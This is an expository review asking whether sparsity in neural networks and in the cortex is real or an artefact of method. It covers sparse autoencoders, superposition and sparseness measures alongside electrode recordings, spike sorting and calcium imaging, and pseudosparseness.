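# Is sparsity a property of neural network representations or a product of the analysis method?

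## What does it mean to call a brain or a network sparse?

A sparse code uses only a few of its many elements at a time. Neuroscientists use the term for populations of nerve cells in which few cells fire in response to any one sight or sound. Machine learning researchers use it for the numbers inside an artificial neural network when a few of them, or a few learned patterns, account for most of what the network represents at that moment. The two uses share a history. Horace Barlow suggested in 1961 that the brain reduces the number of spikes it needs to transmit a signal. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field showed that an algorithm designed to describe natural images accurately with as little activity as possible learns patterns much like those that excite cells in the primary visual cortex. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models,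 traces the history from that work to the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that safety researchers use to inspect language models.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes the internal state of a language model at one point in a text and rewrites it as a sum of a few patterns out of many thousands. Often a person can name a pattern, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences. The SAE is designed to use few patterns whatever its input, so its output doesn't show that the model itself keeps its information in these pieces. Neuroscientists have disputed for decades whether sparse firing is a property of the cortex or a product of the electrodes, microscopes and statistics used to study it. In both fields, part of the difficulty is that "sparse" has several meanings.

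### Measuring sparseness

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called the activation, for each token. Each number belongs to one unit, which researchers usually call a neuron when it applies its own non-linear function to its input. The counterpart in a brain is the list of firing rates that an experimenter records from a set of cells while an animal looks at a picture.

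Stacked on top of one another, these lists form a table with a row for each input and a column for each unit. Population sparseness measures how few units in a row respond strongly to that input, and lifetime sparseness measures how few inputs in a column make that unit respond strongly. One can be high while the other is low. If one cell in a hundred fires hard at every picture and the others stay silent, population sparseness is at its maximum for every picture, but the active cell's lifetime sparseness is zero. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that the two measures are surprisingly poorly correlated for some codes. In *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021) coined the word "pseudosparseness" for population responses that look sparse individually but resemble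 each other from stimulus to stimulus.

The simplest measure of sparsity is the share of units that are active. L0 is instead the number of non-zero entries, which for an SAE means the average number of active dictionary entries per token. Both measures depend on the threshold for counting a unit as active. Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013), in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, set the threshold at four spikes for groups of eight simulated neurons and point out that a higher threshold gives higher sparseness.

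Other measures use the whole distribution of responses. The Treves-Rolls index, for N units with responses r₁ to r_N, is

a = (Σrᵢ/N)² / (Σrᵢ²/N).

The measure a equals 1 when all units respond equally and 1/N when only one responds, so a low value means a sparse code. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* uses it in this form. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning* uses a rescaled version, S = (1 − a)/(1 − 1/N), which increases with sparsity, from 0 for a dense code to 1 for a single active unit. Anyone comparing values across papers therefore has to check which version each paper uses. Reduced kurtosis, the measure that Lehky and colleagues prefer, measures how heavy the tails of the response distribution are. It is the sum of the fourth powers of the responses' deviations from their mean, divided by (N − 1)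 times the squared variance, minus 3. Subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution a score of 0.

In a group of ten units, one might respond to a picture with strength 8 and another with strength 2, while the other eight are silent. Those eight might instead each respond with strength 0.1.

| Measure | Eight units at 0 | Eight units at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of active units | 20% | 100% |
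| L0 | 2 | 10 |
| Treves-Rolls index a (low = sparse) | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Rescaled index S (high = sparse) | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Reduced kurtosis (high = sparse) | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Weak background activity makes the sparsest-looking code fully dense by the first two measures but barely changes the others. The last two rows rank the two cases in opposite order. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) found the same fragility on artificial data with a known number of active features, which L0 overestimated. One of the measures they preferred divides the sum of the coefficients by the largest coefficient, which would give 1.25 and 1.35 here.

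No sparsity score comes with a cut-off above which a code counts as sparse. Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011), in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*, remark that it is not obvious what absolute standard to apply to the cortex. Two years later, Zylberberg and DeWeese traced much of the confusion in the field to switching between two questions, whether network A is sparser than network B and whether network A is sparse at all. The same measures can be used unchanged on artificial networks. *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas* applies four of them to the units of an image-recognition model, though whether units are the right thing to measure is a separate question.

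### Features and superposition

In language models, many individual neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and most no longer expect a neuron to stand for one thing. They look instead for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, and assume that each feature has a direction in the space of activations.

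This supposition is the linear representation hypothesis. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set it out in the form that later work took up. An activation x is a weighted sum

x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M,

where aᵢ is the direction of feature i and zᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. The features can be complicated functions of the text, and only the last step, from features to activation, has to be a sum. Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be.

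Nothing in the formula requires most of the zᵢ to be zero, so Deng and colleagues treat linearity and sparsity as two hypotheses. Other papers combine them. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) includes a sparse list of coefficients in its definition, and Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume at most K active features per input. They assume sparsity because it helps to recover z from x. If the features outnumber the dimensions, many different lists of coefficients produce the same activation, so z cannot in general be recovered, but it can be if few coefficients are non-zero and the directions are suitably spread. As a result, "evidence for the linear representation hypothesis" refers to both linearity and sparsity in some papers and only to linearity in others.

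Superposition is the hypothesis that networks exploit this by storing more features than they have dimensions, along overlapping directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through the smallest possible case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The network stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂. The positive part of h gives the first feature, and the positive part of −h gives the second. This works unless both are on, in which case h = 0 and both look absent. With p = 0.01, this readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. With p = 0.5, it recovers none. A purely linear readout never recovers more than half, however rare the features are, so rarity improves recovery here only with a non-linear readout. The limit on linear readouts is specific to this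 example. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that they can work for a number of features exponential in the number of neurons, and *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) separately defines superposed features that a linear readout can recover and those that need a non-linear one.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can find such arrangements. They trained small networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five features were usually present, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it represented more of them, in directions that overlapped. This is good evidence that networks can use superposition. But the experimenters generated the inputs and chose how often each feature was zero, so the results don't show whether features are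 that rare in the real text a language model processes.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network holds sparse features in superposition, it may be possible to recover them from its activations alone. Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* first tried this on artificial data with twice as many directions as dimensions. A very simple autoencoder recovered the directions almost completely, which slightly surprised the researchers. On a small language model, the diagnostic plots looked so different from those for the artificial data that the researchers could not tell whether the autoencoder had found the right features. Bricken and colleagues then applied a similar design to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries.

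The method has three parts. The encoder multiplies an activation x by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset, which gives one number for each entry of the dictionary. The dictionary usually has many more entries than x has dimensions.

An activation rule then sets most of these numbers to zero. The original rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the others to zero. BatchTopK makes the same selection across a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens keep more than k numbers and others fewer. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each entry and sets the entry to zero if it falls below that threshold. The result is the code z, whose entries are called latents. The term is neutral because a latent may or may not match a feature of the network.

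The decoder multiplies each active latent by its direction in the dictionary and adds up the results, plus an offset, to give the reconstruction x̂. Training adjusts encoder and decoder together to make the following loss small:

||x − x̂||² + λ||z||₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the sizes of all the latents, multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. This sum stands in for L0, which changes in jumps and is therefore hard to train on. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the reconstruction term keeps the encoder from producing sparse labels that do not preserve the activation. Without the penalty, nothing would favour few latents over many. The dictionary directions also need a fixed length. Otherwise, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains, training could double every direction and halve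 every latent, which would shrink the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

TopK needs no such penalty because its rule fixes the number of active latents. With k = 32, L0 is at most 32 whether the input is English prose, computer code or random noise. A penalty controls L0 less directly, but a researcher can still lower L0 by raising λ. In both cases, L0 is closer to a setting than to a measurement. The reconstruction error at that setting is more informative, but even that means little without knowing how well a suitable dictionary could reconstruct arbitrary data.

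### Sparse in which description?

Whether an activation is sparse depends on the directions used to describe it. The activation (1, 1) is completely dense in the neuron basis, which describes a layer by its own units, because both entries are non-zero. If a direction along (1, 1) is added to the dictionary, a single non-zero entry can describe the same activation.

The same happens to whole codes. Shi and colleagues take two features that each align with one neuron and rotate the pair by 45 degrees, so that each neuron responds to both features. The feature directions are still at right angles, no information is lost, and there is no superposition, but someone counting active neurons would see a denser, more muddled layer. In some parts of a network, neurons are arguably the natural units because the network applies a non-linear function to each one separately. Elhage and colleagues call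 this a privileged basis. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a model's vocabulary, have no privileged basis. Multiplying them by any invertible matrix and reversing the change in the next set of weights would leave the model's output unchanged, so the number of non-zero coordinates in an embedding depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

A larger dictionary makes this problem worse because it can reduce the number of active latents without changing the reconstruction. Suppose two properties each occur on 10% of tokens and occur together on 5%. With one latent for each property, they contribute an average of 0.20 active latents per token. If a third latent replaces both whenever the properties occur together, the average falls to 0.15 and the reconstruction stays the same. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, show that this kind of splitting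 always lowers L0 when the properties overlap. Peng and colleagues give an everyday example in which someone whose window looks out on a tree beside a sidewalk coins the word "sidewalktree". The new word shortens their daily description of the view, but to describe a tree on its own they have to add "nosidewalk".

In the extreme case, the dictionary contains every data point as its own entry. Each data point then needs exactly one active entry, so L0 is 1 and the reconstruction error is zero, whether the data are language model activations, photographs or pure noise. The usual training penalties do little to prevent this because, as *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) observes, they act on the code of each sample and do not explicitly control how many entries the whole data set uses.

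Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to charge for the size of the dictionary by counting bits. To send an activation to someone who already has the dictionary, one must give the value of each active entry and also its address, at a cost of roughly

L0 × (B + log₂D)

bits, where D is the number of entries and B the precision of each value. For an SAE on GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, they take L0 = 65, D = 25,000 and B = 7, which comes to about 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 raw numbers costs 5,376. For a dictionary with one entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens they print 13,993 bits, but this looks like a slip. The address takes about 1,999 bits, and the printed figure multiplies it by 7 where their formula adds 7, which would give about 2,006. The SAE still has the shortest code, by a much smaller margin. It also has an unfair advantage, since it reproduces only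 93% of the variance and the other two codes are exact. Then again, the sum leaves out the cost of writing down the dictionary, and for the giant one that cost would be absurd.

"These activations are sparse" is meaningless without a dictionary size, an acceptable reconstruction error, and a comparison. "A dictionary of 25,000 entries reproduces 93% of the variance with 65 active entries per token" provides the first two. The comparison must apply the same procedure to a null model, meaning data or a network that lacks the structure in question. If the null model does just as well, the method produced the low number of active entries (L0). If it does clearly worse, the difference needs explaining, though other dictionaries may fit the original activations too.

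### Four claims behind the word "real"

Someone who says a network's sparsity is real may mean that the input data are sparse, that the activations have sparse statistics, that training made the activations sparse, or that the network computes with the sparse parts. These claims can be true or false in almost any combination, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

The easiest claim to believe is that the input data are sparse. Most sentences are neither about DNA nor in Arabic. Bricken and colleagues found that Arabic script makes up just 0.13% of their model's training tokens. If a network did little more than pass its input along, this rarity could show up in the results of any tool used to examine its activations.

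The statistical claim is about how activations are distributed, regardless of what produced them. Deng and colleagues addressed it by comparing activations with control data, including random draws from a Gaussian distribution. Most cortical recordings also bear on this claim, because they measure how responses are distributed, not how the rest of the brain uses them.

Showing that training makes a network sparse requires comparing it with an untrained one. If an SAE found equally tidy latents in a network with random weights, that would count against training as the source of the sparseness, but not against sparseness in the text. Tracking sparseness during learning is a poor substitute for this comparison, because the direction of change can mostly reflect where the network started. Recordings from young ferrets had shown activity in the visual cortex becoming less sparse as the animals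 matured, which seemed to refute the theory that the cortex learns a sparse code. Zylberberg and DeWeese then trained the same simulated network from two starting points. Sparseness fell during training when the network started with high firing thresholds and strong inhibition, and rose when it started with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both runs ended at a similar level of sparseness, with units that matched those of monkey visual cortex about equally well.

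Whether the network computes with the sparse parts is the hardest of the four to establish, and it probably matters most to anyone who wants to oversee a model by looking inside it. Testing it requires intervening on the network. Bricken and colleagues recognised that their latents could in theory reflect only structure in the training data, with no relevance to what the network does. To test this, they set the latent for Arabic script to zero. The model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, which is decent evidence that it uses this direction, but the result does not extend to every latent. Shi and colleagues describe a case from work by Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to the area around one direction along which activations varied a great deal. Replacing the model's values along that direction, after the first token, barely changed its output, so the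 SAE had faithfully described variation that the model hardly used. One of the people behind Conjecture's report later wrote that SAEs find separable directions, which need not be the ones the network uses. Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", and declined to take a side.

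## Do recordings show that the cortex fires sparsely, or do the instruments make it look so?

Nobody can yet record every cell in a patch of cortex to measure how sparsely it fires. A cubic millimetre of mouse cortex holds about 92,000 neurons, according to *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, and a single electrode can in theory distinguish at most about 100 of them. Neuroscientists therefore sample cells by putting metal or silicon electrodes between them, pressing glass pipettes against single cells, or making cells produce a glowing protein and watching them through a microscope. Electrodes between cells tend to make the cortex look busier than it is, and the microscope tends to make it look quieter, so it matters which method a claim of sparse firing comes from.

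### Electrodes and busy cells

For decades most recordings came from a single metal microelectrode. The experimenter lowered it through the cortex, searching for spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal, and stopped at a cell that fired vigorously. Levenstein and Okun (2022), in *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking*, point out that this biases the data toward fast-firing cells. They also count hundreds of neurons within range of the tip, and infer that vigorous cells must be uncommon if experimenters had to search for one.

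Silicon probes with many recording sites have largely replaced the single wire, and experimenters insert them without first searching for active neurons. A second bias remains in the software that works out which spike came from which neuron. This step, called spike sorting, is needed because a recording site between cells picks up several neurons at once. In the usual procedure, a program filters the voltage trace, keeps each deflection larger than about three to five times the noise, describes its shape with a few numbers and groups similar shapes into clusters. Each well-separated cluster counts as one neuron. A neuron that fires only a handful of times leaves too few points to form a cluster, so it isn't counted.

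*Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* (Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga, 2015) describes a test in which three experts sorted simulated recordings of 2 to 20 neurons without knowing the right answer. With up to four neurons, the number that published studies typically report, the sorting was almost perfect. With more, the number of neurons identified levelled off at eight to ten, and the missed neurons were mostly those that fired least. Very selective neurons are also easy to miss, because they stay quiet unless the experimenter happens to present the right stimulus. For both reasons, the cells that reach the published data fire more than the typical cell does.

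### The missing neurons

Recordings made inside and outside the same cells in rat hippocampus suggest that an electrode can detect neurons up to about 50 micrometres away. Rey and colleagues estimate that about a hundred neurons lie within that distance, yet a single recording channel usually detects fewer than ten. If the rest are healthy and in range, they may hardly ever fire. This idea was named "dark matter" in 2006, after the matter that astronomers infer but cannot detect. Levenstein and Okun recall suggestions that more than 90% of cortical neurons are silent.

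The estimate of missing neurons subtracts the number recorded from an assumed number within the electrode's range, and the assumed number is uncertain. *Local Circuit Analysis with Integrated LargeScale Recording of Neuronal Activity and Optogenetics* assumes a range of 140 micrometres for a tetrode (four wires bundled together) in the hippocampus. That puts about 1,000 neurons in range, of which software can separate 5 to 15, so around 99% are missing. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings*, which checked probes against pipettes touching the same cells, found no large spike from farther than 48 micrometres. At 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre, a sphere 50 micrometres in radius holds only about 48 neurons. If software separated 10 of them, about 79% would still be missing.

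An electrode can also miss neurons for reasons other than silence, so counting the neurons it detects can't distinguish quiet cells from dead ones. The electrode may have killed some of them. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* lists early proposals that insertion ruptures cells, that torn membrane coats the electrode, that the tip ends up inside a neighbouring glial cell (a non-neuronal support cell), or that the electrode surface is damaged. This line of thought has dominated the design of neural implants. Rey and colleagues add that the body of the probe may electrically insulate nearby cells. Other neurons may be alive and firing, but with spikes too small to sort. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* puts the share of neurons reported as active at about 50% for optical methods and under 10% for electrodes, which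 suggests that electrodes miss many active cells too.

The gap is smaller with current probes. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*, calculated that the excitatory cells they found in mouse visual cortex implied a density of 42,000 per cubic millimetre. The known density is about 90,000, so they were missing roughly half the cells.

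Levenstein and Okun think slow-firing neurons can account for that missing half. Software can sort some of the spikes a probe records by neuron. The rest, called the hash, typically amount to 20–50% of the number of sorted spikes. The slower half of the sorted neurons produces 8.7% of the sorted spikes. If there are as many missing neurons as sorted ones, and they all fire like that slower half, they would add spikes equal to about 17% of the sorted total, which fits within the hash. Levenstein and Okun conclude that dark matter is "a non-problem", because the missing neurons do fire, but slowly. Their arithmetic works, but nobody has traced the hash to those neurons.

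### Finding cells by touch

A better test would find neurons without waiting for them to fire. Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador did this with glass pipettes in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex* (2008). A pipette's electrical resistance rises when its tip touches a cell, so the experimenter knows the cell is there before it spikes. This method, called cell-attached or juxtacellular recording, is slow because it records one cell at a time, and the sample is small. The main analysis covered 145 neurons in the primary auditory cortex of awake rats whose heads were held still.

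The experimenters played tones lasting a tenth of a second to most of the cells, and frequency sweeps, bursts of noise, or natural sounds such as the calls of a jaguar and a bowhead whale to smaller groups. They did not search for the sound that drove each neuron most strongly, because they wanted to know how the whole population responds to an ordinary sound.

A response counted as "well driven" if the firing rate rose more than 20 spikes per second above the neuron's baseline. That is only one extra spike in the 50-millisecond windows used, so the criterion isn't demanding. For every type of sound, fewer than 5% of responses met it. A looser test required only a statistically detectable increase, and by that test about 10% of neurons responded in any one window. Half of the neurons tested showed no significant change in response to any sound at any point.

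The rates were also very unequal. Before a tone, the median neuron fired 2.8 times per second, but a few very active neurons raised the mean to 4.9. Half of all the spikes came from just 23 neurons, 16% of the sample. The distribution was roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the rates followed a bell curve. The sparseness came from the half of the neurons that did not respond, and from responses that were brief and mostly small. Narrow tuning did not cause it, since neurons that responded at all often did so to a wide range of frequencies. In the first 50 milliseconds of a tone, the mean rate rose to 7.0 spikes per second, with most of the extra spikes coming from a small minority of neurons. This explains how a brain scan can show a clear reaction to a sound even when most neurons do not respond to it.

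The study included only cells that fired at least once, which excluded glia but would also have excluded any neuron that never fired. The lognormal fit also left out every frequency band in which a neuron produced no spikes. Both choices removed data from the quiet end of the distribution, so the study is much better evidence that few neurons respond strongly than it is about how many never respond. It may even understate sparseness among excitatory cells, which make up most of the cortex, because the seven most responsive neurons all had the narrow spikes typical of inhibitory cells.

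For the number of silent cells, Levenstein and Okun cite later juxtacellular recordings by O'Connor and colleagues in mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Only 14 of 106 neurons (13%) fired less than once in 100 seconds, far below 90%. Other regions can be much quieter. In the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* found 163 of 190 recorded cells silent while rats explored. Injecting current readily made such cells fire, so they were alive.

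Saak Ovsepian has argued that the great majority of neurons in an intact brain are permanently silent. Neuroskeptic (2019) discusses his paper in *Silent Neurons* and is unconvinced. For the neocortex, the barrel cortex count supports that doubt.

### Counting cells under the microscope

Calcium imaging avoids the search. Calcium flows into a neuron when it fires, and researchers can make neurons produce a protein that glows more brightly when calcium binds to it. A two-photon microscope then shows hundreds of cells at once.

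In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues used this method on the primary visual cortex (V1) of two awake macaques. They recorded 1,225 neurons in one monkey and 982 in the other, all in layer 2, near the surface. Each monkey saw 2,250 patches of natural scenes, three times each, for one second at a time. A response counted as strong if it exceeded half of that neuron's largest response to any image. On average, an image evoked strong responses in 6.0 neurons (0.49%) in the first monkey and 4.1 (0.42%) in the second. Most neurons responded strongly to at least one image.

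Tang and colleagues describe this as ten times sparser than earlier estimates. The figure is not comparable with the 5% from rat auditory cortex because the criteria differ too much. A neuron that never exceeds 10 spikes per second could never be "well driven" in the rat study, but it could easily pass half its own maximum, the threshold in the monkey study. The monkey measure also depends on the size of the image set, because adding images can raise a neuron's maximum but never lower it. Responses that once counted as strong can then fall below half the new maximum.

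Tang and colleagues also report that the average neuron responded strongly to 0.49% of the images in one monkey and 0.41% in the other. These averages must match the earlier ones, apart from rounding, because both count the same strong responses, one by neuron and the other by image. Tang and colleagues take the match as a sign that population and lifetime sparseness go together, but it would occur in any data set.

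Their decoding test is more persuasive. They trained a simple classifier to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey was looking at. It was right 54% of the time for one monkey and 38% for the other, where guessing would give 0.04%. When they kept only the strongest 0.5% of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28% and 21%. When they removed that 0.5% instead, accuracy fell by about half. So the few strong responses carry a lot of information for their number, but not all of it, since reaching 99% of the full accuracy took the top 30–40% of responses. These responses were ranked by absolute strength. When each neuron's responses were measured against its own peak, as in the sparseness figure, reaching half the full accuracy took 1.5% of responses.

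The 0.5% figure could be too high or too low. The cells were dim at rest, so Tang and colleagues located them by their responses to the images. Neurons that never responded are therefore missing from the total, which makes the population look less sparse than it is. They also acknowledge that calcium signals are unreliable below about 10 spikes per second, and they chose the half-maximum criterion partly because weak activity affects it less. This makes the count of strong responses reasonably reliable, but it does not show that the remaining 99.5% of neurons were silent.

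### One cortex, two instruments

In calcium imaging, a burst of spikes produces a disproportionately large glow, while an isolated spike produces a very faint one. Siegle and colleagues note that in recordings that tracked the same cells with a pipette and a microscope, the software missed about 75% of the 100-millisecond windows in which a cell had fired. Huang and Ledochowitsch (2021) caution that the relation between spikes and glow may also differ from neuron to neuron, for instance because some produce more of the fluorescent protein.

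Siegle and colleagues compared two large data sets from the same five visual areas in mice. One came from imaging 41,578 neurons in 170 mice, and the other from recording 11,030 neurons in 52 other mice with silicon probes. Both groups of mice watched the same gratings, photographs and film clips on nearly identical equipment. Neurons preferred the same stimuli in both data sets, but a larger share of neurons responded in the electrode recordings, and the responsive neurons were more selective in the imaging data. The measure of selectivity was lifetime sparseness, so someone with only the imaging data would have concluded that the neurons fire more sparsely than the electrode recordings indicate.

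Matching the recordings by cortical layer or by how much the mice ran made little difference to the gap. Siegle and colleagues also used electrodes to record from mice that produced the glowing protein, in case the protein changed how neurons behave, and the gap remained.

Converting the electrode data into simulated imaging data did narrow the gap. A model of how the protein responds to calcium turned the recorded spikes into an artificial fluorescence signal for each neuron, which was then analysed with the same software as the real images. Nearly every neuron became more selective. The distance between the two distributions of lifetime sparseness for moving gratings, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap), fell from 0.41 to 0.14. Two random samples of the imaging data differ by about 0.06 on this scale, so the calcium signal and its processing explain most, but not all, of the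 gap. More of the gap remained for photographs and films than for moving gratings.

The processing matters as much as the chemistry. The software that turned the glow into separate events used a sparsity penalty, closely related to the one used to train an SAE. Siegle and colleagues set its strength, λ, according to the noise in each neuron's signal. One example neuron scored 0.91 for orientation selectivity with the penalty and 0.45 with a method that had no penalty. Across the population, removing the penalty made imaged neurons look less selective than those recorded with electrodes, which reverses the original finding. But the unpenalised result isn't necessarily right, because that method reported false events in 21% of the windows tested, compared with 8% with the penalty.

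Siegle and colleagues had expected spikes missed by imaging to explain the difference in how many neurons respond, but converting recorded spikes into simulated fluorescence barely changed the share of responsive neurons. The difference seems to come mostly from the electrode recordings. Electrodes miss quiet neurons, and spike sorting sometimes assigns a neuron its neighbour's spikes, so that an unresponsive cell appears to respond. The two methods' shares of responsive neurons were closest when Siegle and colleagues kept only the most active imaged neurons (between 7% and 39%, depending on the area) or only the electrode recordings with no detectable contamination. But the first filter worsened the mismatch in selectivity, because the most active imaged neurons were also the most selective.

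Some of the gap in selectivity is still unexplained. The electrode recordings may contain contamination that the usual check cannot detect, or inserting a probe may temporarily raise activity around it. Siegle and colleagues also suggest that calcium inside a neuron may reflect information about the stimulus that its spikes do not. Their comparison can't be used to correct the 0.5% figure from monkeys, because it used a different species and version of the protein, and measured lifetime rather than population sparseness.

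### Quiet by inhibition

A neuron that looks silent under the microscope might be firing undetected, or it might be a healthy cell that the surrounding circuit is inhibiting. Gauld, Packer and colleagues (2024) found evidence of inhibition in *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition*. They trained mice to judge which side's whiskers had moved more, and imaged the upper layers of barrel cortex. About 14% of neurons preferred movement on one side, 14% the other, and 72% had no significant preference. They call this last group non-coding, but allow that it may encode something the task didn't test.

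The researchers then used light to activate small groups of neurons, typically about 19 at a time, as the whiskers moved. This shifted the mice's choices, and most of the effect came from activating non-coding neurons. The whisker movement also triggered strong inhibition, which suppressed the non-coding neurons more than the others. The 72% figure has all the weaknesses of calcium imaging. But the non-coding neurons are functional, since they fired when illuminated and changed the mice's decisions. Inhibition provides a biological explanation for their silence.

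### The energy budget

One argument for sparse firing is based on energy use and needs no recordings of single cells. After each spike, a neuron uses energy to pump ions back across its membrane, so the energy supply limits the number of spikes. Tang and colleagues cite Lennie's 2003 paper *The cost of cortical computation* for an estimate that fewer than 1% of neurons in any brain area should be substantially active at once. *Commonly Overlooked Factors in Biocompatibility Studies of Neural Implants* describes a similar argument for the human brain, which takes 20% of the oxygen a person uses and, on this view, can still sustain only occasional spiking from a small subset of neurons.

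The energy argument doesn't rely on electrodes or microscopes, so the problems described above don't affect it. But energy limits only the total number of spikes, not how they are distributed across neurons. An average of 0.5 spikes per second could mean that 1% of neurons fire at 50 spikes per second while the rest stay silent, or that every neuron fires once every two seconds. Only the first is a sparse code in the usual sense, and we need recordings to tell which is closer to what the cortex does.

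The recordings don't fit the 1% figure well either. Hromádka and colleagues measured an average of 4.9 spikes per second in rats before a tone, about ten times the average in that example. Differences between species may explain some of this gap. Still, the energy argument supports low average firing much better than any particular percentage.

### Unequal firing under every instrument

The least certain figures are the shares of neurons that respond. Siegle and colleagues tested four kinds of stimulus and counted a neuron as responding reliably to one if it responded on at least 25% of trials. In the imaging data, the largest group of neurons responded reliably to none of the four, and only about 10% responded to all of them. In the electrode data, every neuron responded reliably to at least one, and about 40% responded to all four. Raising the threshold for the electrode data to 40% of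 trials made the two sets of results look much alike. The share of the visual cortex reported to respond to a stimulus therefore depends partly on the instrument and the threshold.

The evidence that neurons fire unequally is much stronger. Levenstein and Okun measured the share of all spikes produced by the slower-firing half of neurons, which would be 50% if every neuron fired equally. It was 8.7% for silicon probes in mouse visual cortex and 4.1% for juxtacellular recordings in barrel cortex. The comparison mixes two areas and two kinds of behaviour, so the exact difference between the figures doesn't mean much. The probe figure is the stronger evidence of inequality, because probes miss slow neurons, which should make firing look more equal than it is. Calcium signals vary over a similarly wide range from cell to cell.

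Levenstein and Okun estimate from the juxtacellular data that in a column of mouse sensory cortex about 15% of neurons are silent, about 25% fire between once in 100 seconds and once a second, and about 25% fire more than ten times a second. A minority of neurons therefore does most of the firing, and most of the others fire a little. But these rates are averages over time, and they would look the same if one busy minority responded to every stimulus.

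## When does a high sparseness score not mean a sparse code?

If the same minority of neurons responds to every stimulus, each response looks sparse but carries little information about what the animal saw. Standard sparseness scores don't detect this because researchers compute them separately for each stimulus and then average them. Some neuroscientists also use "sparse" to mean a low average firing rate. Sachdev, Krause and Mazer (2012), in *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices*, find this usage mostly in research on touch and warn that "sparse coding and sparse activity are not the same thing".

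### The same cells every time

Lehky and colleagues simulated two populations of 100 neurons, each responding to 10,000 stimuli. In both, the responses to any one stimulus follow the same lopsided distribution, with many weak responses and a few strong ones. In one population, each stimulus excites a new random set of cells. In the other, each cell responds identically to every stimulus, so the same cells always respond most strongly. Both populations have a reduced kurtosis of 1.705, because kurtosis depends only on the list of response strengths and not on which cell produced which. The same is true of L0, the share of active units and the Treves-Rolls index. But the population with fixed responders transmits no information about the stimulus, because its response never changes.

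To tell the two apart, Lehky and colleagues correlate the responses of all the cells to one stimulus with the same cells' responses to another, then average the correlations over all pairs of stimuli. This average, the pseudosparseness index, is 0 when each stimulus excites a new random set of cells and 1 when the responses are the same for every stimulus.

They then computed the index for 15 data sets from 11 macaques, covering seven areas of cortex that respond to visual stimuli, and it ranged from 0.59 to 0.98. In one monkey's V1 it was 0.78 for both gratings and natural images, and the most active cells were largely the same in both cases. The 66 cells' average responses to gratings and to natural images had a correlation of 0.987.

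A simple calculation helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose each cell's response is a fixed level of its own plus a part that varies independently from stimulus to stimulus. The expected correlation between the responses to two stimuli is then

V_fixed / (V_fixed + V_varying),

where the V's are the variances of the two parts across cells. For the two monkeys' pooled V1 data the index was 0.72. On this reading, 72% of the variance between cells stayed the same whatever the monkey saw, and 28% depended on the stimulus.

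That 28% could still be sparse. If a different handful of cells responded to each picture, on top of very uneven background firing, the index would still be high. A high index therefore shows that uneven background firing may have inflated the sparseness score, but not that the stimulus-dependent part of the response is dense. Lehky and colleagues write that reported sparseness "may in some cases" be pseudosparseness, and the index supports little more than that.

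Lehky and colleagues' own model supports the same conclusion. Each model cell responds most strongly to one point in a two-dimensional space of stimuli and less strongly to points farther away. Each also has a randomly assigned baseline, its firing rate without any stimulus. With realistic-looking settings, the sparseness index was 0.737. It fell to 0.328 when they gave every cell the same baseline and changed nothing else. Raising or lowering all the baselines together made little difference, so variation in baselines between cells, rather than their overall level, was raising the index. Much of the remaining 0.328 arose because the stimuli covered only part of the space, so cells tuned to other parts stayed quiet. A wider range of stimuli lowered the index further.

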